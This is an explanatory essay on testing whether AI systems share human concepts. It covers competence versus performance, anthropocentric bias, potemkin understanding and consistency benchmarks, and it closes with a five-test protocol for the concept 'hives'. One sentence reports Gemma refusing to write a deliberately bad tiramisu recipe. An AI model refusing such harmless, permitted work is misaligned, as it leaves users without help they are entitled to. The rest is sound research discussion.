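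In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that attaching a language model to a robot does not by itself give the model any new power to refer. That depends on whether training has shaped the model's internal states to guide successful action. This is more likely in systems such as Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, the robot's sense of its own position and records of its movements together. Using a language model to control a robot when nobody trained it to do so is more like hammering in a tent peg with a shoe, which was not made for that purpose.

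A robot's body also differs greatly from a human one. A robot that packs boxes may represent weight and grip in ways that depend on its own hands, but it has no skin that could break out in hives. Barsalou would still expect its concepts to be distinctly nonhuman. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a similar possibility for AI systems with or without bodies. Because these systems learn in unusual ways, what they represent may be partly or wholly "alien", even when they learned it from human text. In that case, a model might use the word "grip" correctly in every conversation, while the internal states that guide its robotic hand group things in a way people have no word for.

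## How should tests of AI systems allow for different processing?

Anyone who tests an AI system for a human concept has to allow for two possibilities. A robot might use the word "grip" correctly without sharing the human concept, or it might share the concept but misuse the word because of a faulty sensor.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists face the same problem with children and animals. They distinguish *competence*, what a thinker knows or can do, from *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction partly because fluent speakers make slips of the tongue and get lost in long sentences. These speakers know the grammar but run out of memory or attention.

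*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall. Yet they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they probably do expect unsupported things to fall and just have poor control of their hands. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some signs but not the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

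Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should be fair to both, and suggests three ways to achieve this. One is to give machines human limitations. People may miss the faint changes in adversarial examples because they look at a screen through imperfect eyes, while a network receives the exact value of every pixel. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks and searched for changes to pictures that would still make the networks call a cat a dog. The altered cats looked like dogs to people too, at least when they saw the pictures briefly.

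Another way is to give people a machine's limitations. Some networks label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", but they have to choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose from such labels in Zhou and Firestone's experiments, they agreed with the networks more often than chance.

A fair test sometimes needs different materials for people and AI systems. People can recognize an airplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply when the patch is below a certain size. The accuracy of networks seemed to decline gradually, until researchers tested them on patches selected using the networks themselves and found the same sharp drop.

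A difference remained in judging whether two shapes are the same, which people find trivial. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks on this task, and all nine did little or no better than chance. They blamed the networks' architecture, in which signals only travel forward. That explanation may be too strong. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) studied visual reasoning tasks in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* and concluded that feedback connections might not be necessary for such tasks.

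One risk of Firestone's approach is that a determined defender of an AI system could blame every failure on some obstacle. That explanation is worth accepting only if the system does better once researchers remove the obstacle.

### Two opposite mistakes

Suppose a chatbot gives the same advice about hives as a doctor. We might be wrong to infer that it has the doctor's concept of hives, but we might also be wrong to deny this just because it reached the advice differently. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call the first mistake *anthropomorphic* bias and the second *anthropocentric* bias. They think researchers guard against the first much more carefully.

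One form of anthropocentric bias is *auxiliary oversight*, which means treating a failure as proof of incompetence when something else caused it. For example, a model may do badly when asked which of two sentences is more grammatical, yet assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied". Such a model is sensitive to the grammar but bad at answering questions about it. In another case, people seemed better than models at following deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice. When the prompt included a few examples, the models did at least as well.

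When an AI system fails a test, it can be hard to tell whether it lacks the competence being tested or some other obstacle prevented it from succeeding. Language models do well at puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABD, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet, found that models did worse, and concluded that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run a program. Millière and Rathkopf think this difficulty could explain the gap between models and people, because people can look back at the printed alphabet. If a model still failed after getting help with the counting, Lewis and Mitchell would have a stronger case.

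The other form of the bias is *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a method must be inferior if people don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a network with its own general method of addition is competent at adding, while one that looks up memorized sums is not, because it can't handle new sums. This is a good standard for whether a system can add, but it doesn't settle whether the system has the human concept of addition. Someone who thinks that different algorithms amount to different concepts could agree that the first network is competent and still deny that it has the human concept.

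They also warn that if a competence's definition included its physical implementation, no experiment could show that a silicon system had it.

### What a single score can hide

A model may fail a question in one wording and answer it correctly in another. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measured how often this happens with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the median model, 64% of the problems it got wrong in their original wording had at least one other wording that it got right, and 18% of the problems it originally got right had at least one that it got wrong. A single answer can therefore understate or overstate what a model can do, though for this set the original result usually matched the result for most of the other wordings.

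People and AI systems can also get equal scores but make different mistakes. In the Mind in the Eyes test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose a word for what the person is thinking or feeling. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024) compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with groups of 200 people chosen to match its accuracy, and found that GPT-4o was much more consistent in its mistakes. The researchers attribute this to a fundamental difference in processing, but repeated answers from one model may be more like repeated answers from one person than like answers from 200 people.

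### Potemkin understanding

School exams work because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so a teacher can discover it with a question or two. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a model might misunderstand haikus in ways that no person does, and so pass the exam.

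"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an *interpretation* of a concept as a function *f* that marks each possible use as valid or invalid, and calls the correct interpretation *f*\*. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions chosen so that if a human interpretation agrees with *f*\* on all of them, it must be *f*\*. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it agrees with *f*\* on a keystone but not everywhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

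To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They did much worse at using the concepts they had defined correctly, failing 40% of the time both at writing an example and at editing one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether something was an example, which the paper reports as 0.55 on a scale where 1 is the error rate expected from guessing.

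*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, lists half the published rate for each of the three tasks, although the paper describes doubling only the rate for judging examples. It also objects that the study did not measure how often people make such mistakes, but accepts the results as some evidence that models generalize badly.

Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but the lack of a human comparison matters because some of their tasks are hard. People who can define the sunk cost fallacy may not always recognize it in a stranger's Reddit post. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term *anthropofabulation* for the bias of judging nonhuman performance by an inflated idea of what people can do.

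Some errors may also reflect a lack of information about particular cases. A model that has received only text might misjudge a rhyme because it doesn't know how the words sound, just as a blind person might be wrong about a hippo's colour.

The researchers also tested whether models contradict themselves. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it whether its answer was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the newer o3-mini less than 2%. In another test, models wrote and answered new questions, then graded their own answers, including some deliberately wrong ones. o3-mini gave an unexpected grade about 33% of the time, more often than GPT-4o, so the two tests probably don't measure the same defect.

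These models are now old, but the study gives a good reason not to rely on definitions when testing a model. It gives less reason to think that the models had nonhuman concepts, because someone can misapply a word and still have the concept, as Burge's patient did with "arthritis".

### Right once and right every time

Current models make fewer elementary mistakes than earlier ones, but they still make some. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows several mugs of coffee, and the model has to say how many of those in front have no steam. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions, so the researchers could check whether a model that got one right also got the others right.

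The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions of a question. Part of that fall is expected, since a system that is right 97% of the time and makes mistakes at random would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

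Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive reasoning about pictures, similarly found that only 5% of failures came from faulty logic, and that when five or more models failed the same task, they usually failed for the same reason. A model that miscounts steaming mugs probably hasn't misunderstood steam or counting.

### Evidence of understanding

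In people, defining a haiku, recognizing one and writing one tend to go together, so we rarely have to decide which of these abilities the concept requires. The talk abstract *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) proposes that AI systems may force us to decide. It says that these systems succeed and fail in a pattern unlike that of any naturally intelligent system, and suggests that this may reveal essential features of concepts that earlier research overlooked. Reliability could be one of these features.

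Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, show how people can agree about a system's performance and still disagree about whether it understands. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP has a table of real measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION calculates the distance as ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time, and gets 76% right because it ignores air resistance. But if the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for a fall of 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres.

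On an *ability-based* account, understanding is what a system can do, including in new cases, and its inner workings are only evidence of that. On a *model-based* account, understanding is having the right internal representations or processes, and test scores are the evidence for them. Either account could favour EQUATION, for different reasons. Some philosophers add that a system must have the right causal history or experiences.

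Chen and colleagues recommend choosing an account before interpreting the results. They also recommend specifying the system, since a chatbot that can run programs may understand something it couldn't understand without them.

### New words or old ones?

Researchers who find a pattern inside a model usually name it after a human concept. In 2017, for example, OpenAI gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that such names encourage people to overlook differences between the pattern and the human concept. They would call what this unit responds to *sentiment*ₘ, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by "sentiment".

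They also propose teaching models new words by adding a word to a model's vocabulary and training only its vector, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In one experiment, Google's Gemma model scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word, *good*ₘ, on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely *good*ₘ", Gemma wrote an effusive one, but when they asked for one that was "extremely not *good*ₘ", it refused, which fits the low scores it often gave to refusals. The new word worked with "not" even though the training had not included negation.

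This is a useful way to find out what a model favours, but it doesn't show that Gemma has a different concept of goodness. A person who loved effusive recipes and hated refusals would just have unusual standards for a good answer. Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines have different concepts, so their experiments can't be evidence for that claim.

They consider the objection that existing words are enough, since a long description can explain almost anything. They reply that short words are easier to combine, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". They also consider the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway, but they expect the opposite, because models that surpass people will have ideas that people lack.

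In *Evolving Minds, Evolving Language*, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz argues that words such as "understand" are inadequate for AI, because they suggest consciousness and responsibility, but also indispensable, because they help us know what to expect. If a chatbot understands hives, we can put some trust in its answers about an unfamiliar case. Someone who calls it a mere pattern-matcher still has to distinguish reliable pattern-matching from unreliable, and so brings back much of what "understand" conveyed. Queloz recommends extending such words to AI but keeping only the implications that hold for machines.

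Of the two proposals, using a new word is safer for a newly discovered internal feature, since nobody yet knows which implications of the human word apply to it, while keeping the human word is more useful for a system whose behaviour researchers have already tested.

### A protocol for one concept

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot shares the concept *hives* with people. They should choose a model whose internal activity they can record and change, and decide in advance whether it may search the web or write out its reasoning. They should also test dermatologists and people without medical training, to see how much people differ from one another. They should give the model and both groups the same photographs and instructions, and ask each question in several wordings. The researchers can then run five tests.

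| Test | Procedure | What success would show | What failure might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Application** | Show hives and similar rashes on light and dark skin, against varied backgrounds | The model picks out the same condition as people | It responds to redness or background, or just sees poorly |
| **Inference** | Ask what to expect if someone has hives, then add that one welt has stayed unchanged for a week | It connects hives with their causes, treatment and usual course, and has doubts about the week-old welt | It has the label without much of the inferential role, or has a false belief about hives |
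| **Transfer** | Ask what would happen if an invented drug blocked histamine for exactly an hour | It can use the concept in new thoughts | It has memorized answers, or the question makes some unrelated demand |
| **Error pattern** | Compare the model's mistakes with people's, photograph by photograph | Its processing profile may resemble a human one | Its profile probably differs, which need not mean that its concept does |
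| **Internal intervention** | Replace its internal state for hives with its state for eczema, without changing the photograph | The same state guides both its diagnosis and its advice | It doesn't use that state, or other parts do the same work |

The error test has to allow for coincidence. Suppose the model and a dermatologist each get 90 of 100 photographs right. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to be right about 81 photographs and both to be wrong about one, so their results would match for 82. We can measure how much they match beyond that:

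(observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

If the model and the dermatologist are both wrong about the same five photographs, and each is wrong about five that the other gets right, their results match for 90 of the 100. The match expected by chance is 0.82, so the score is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The researchers should calculate the same score for pairs of people, and check whether the model and the dermatologist gave the same wrong answers to the five photographs they both got wrong.

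The intervention is most informative if it changes several answers at once. If the model now diagnoses eczema and recommends a moisturizer instead of an antihistamine, the state plays several of the roles we expect of a concept. If only the diagnosis changes, the model may store the name separately from its medical knowledge. The researchers should also try a random change of the same size. If that disrupts the answers in the same way, the original result is weak evidence that the state represents hives.

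A model could pass the tests of application, inference and transfer and still make mistakes unlike any person's. Researchers could then report that its concept has the same reference as the human one and much of the same inferential role, but a different processing profile.
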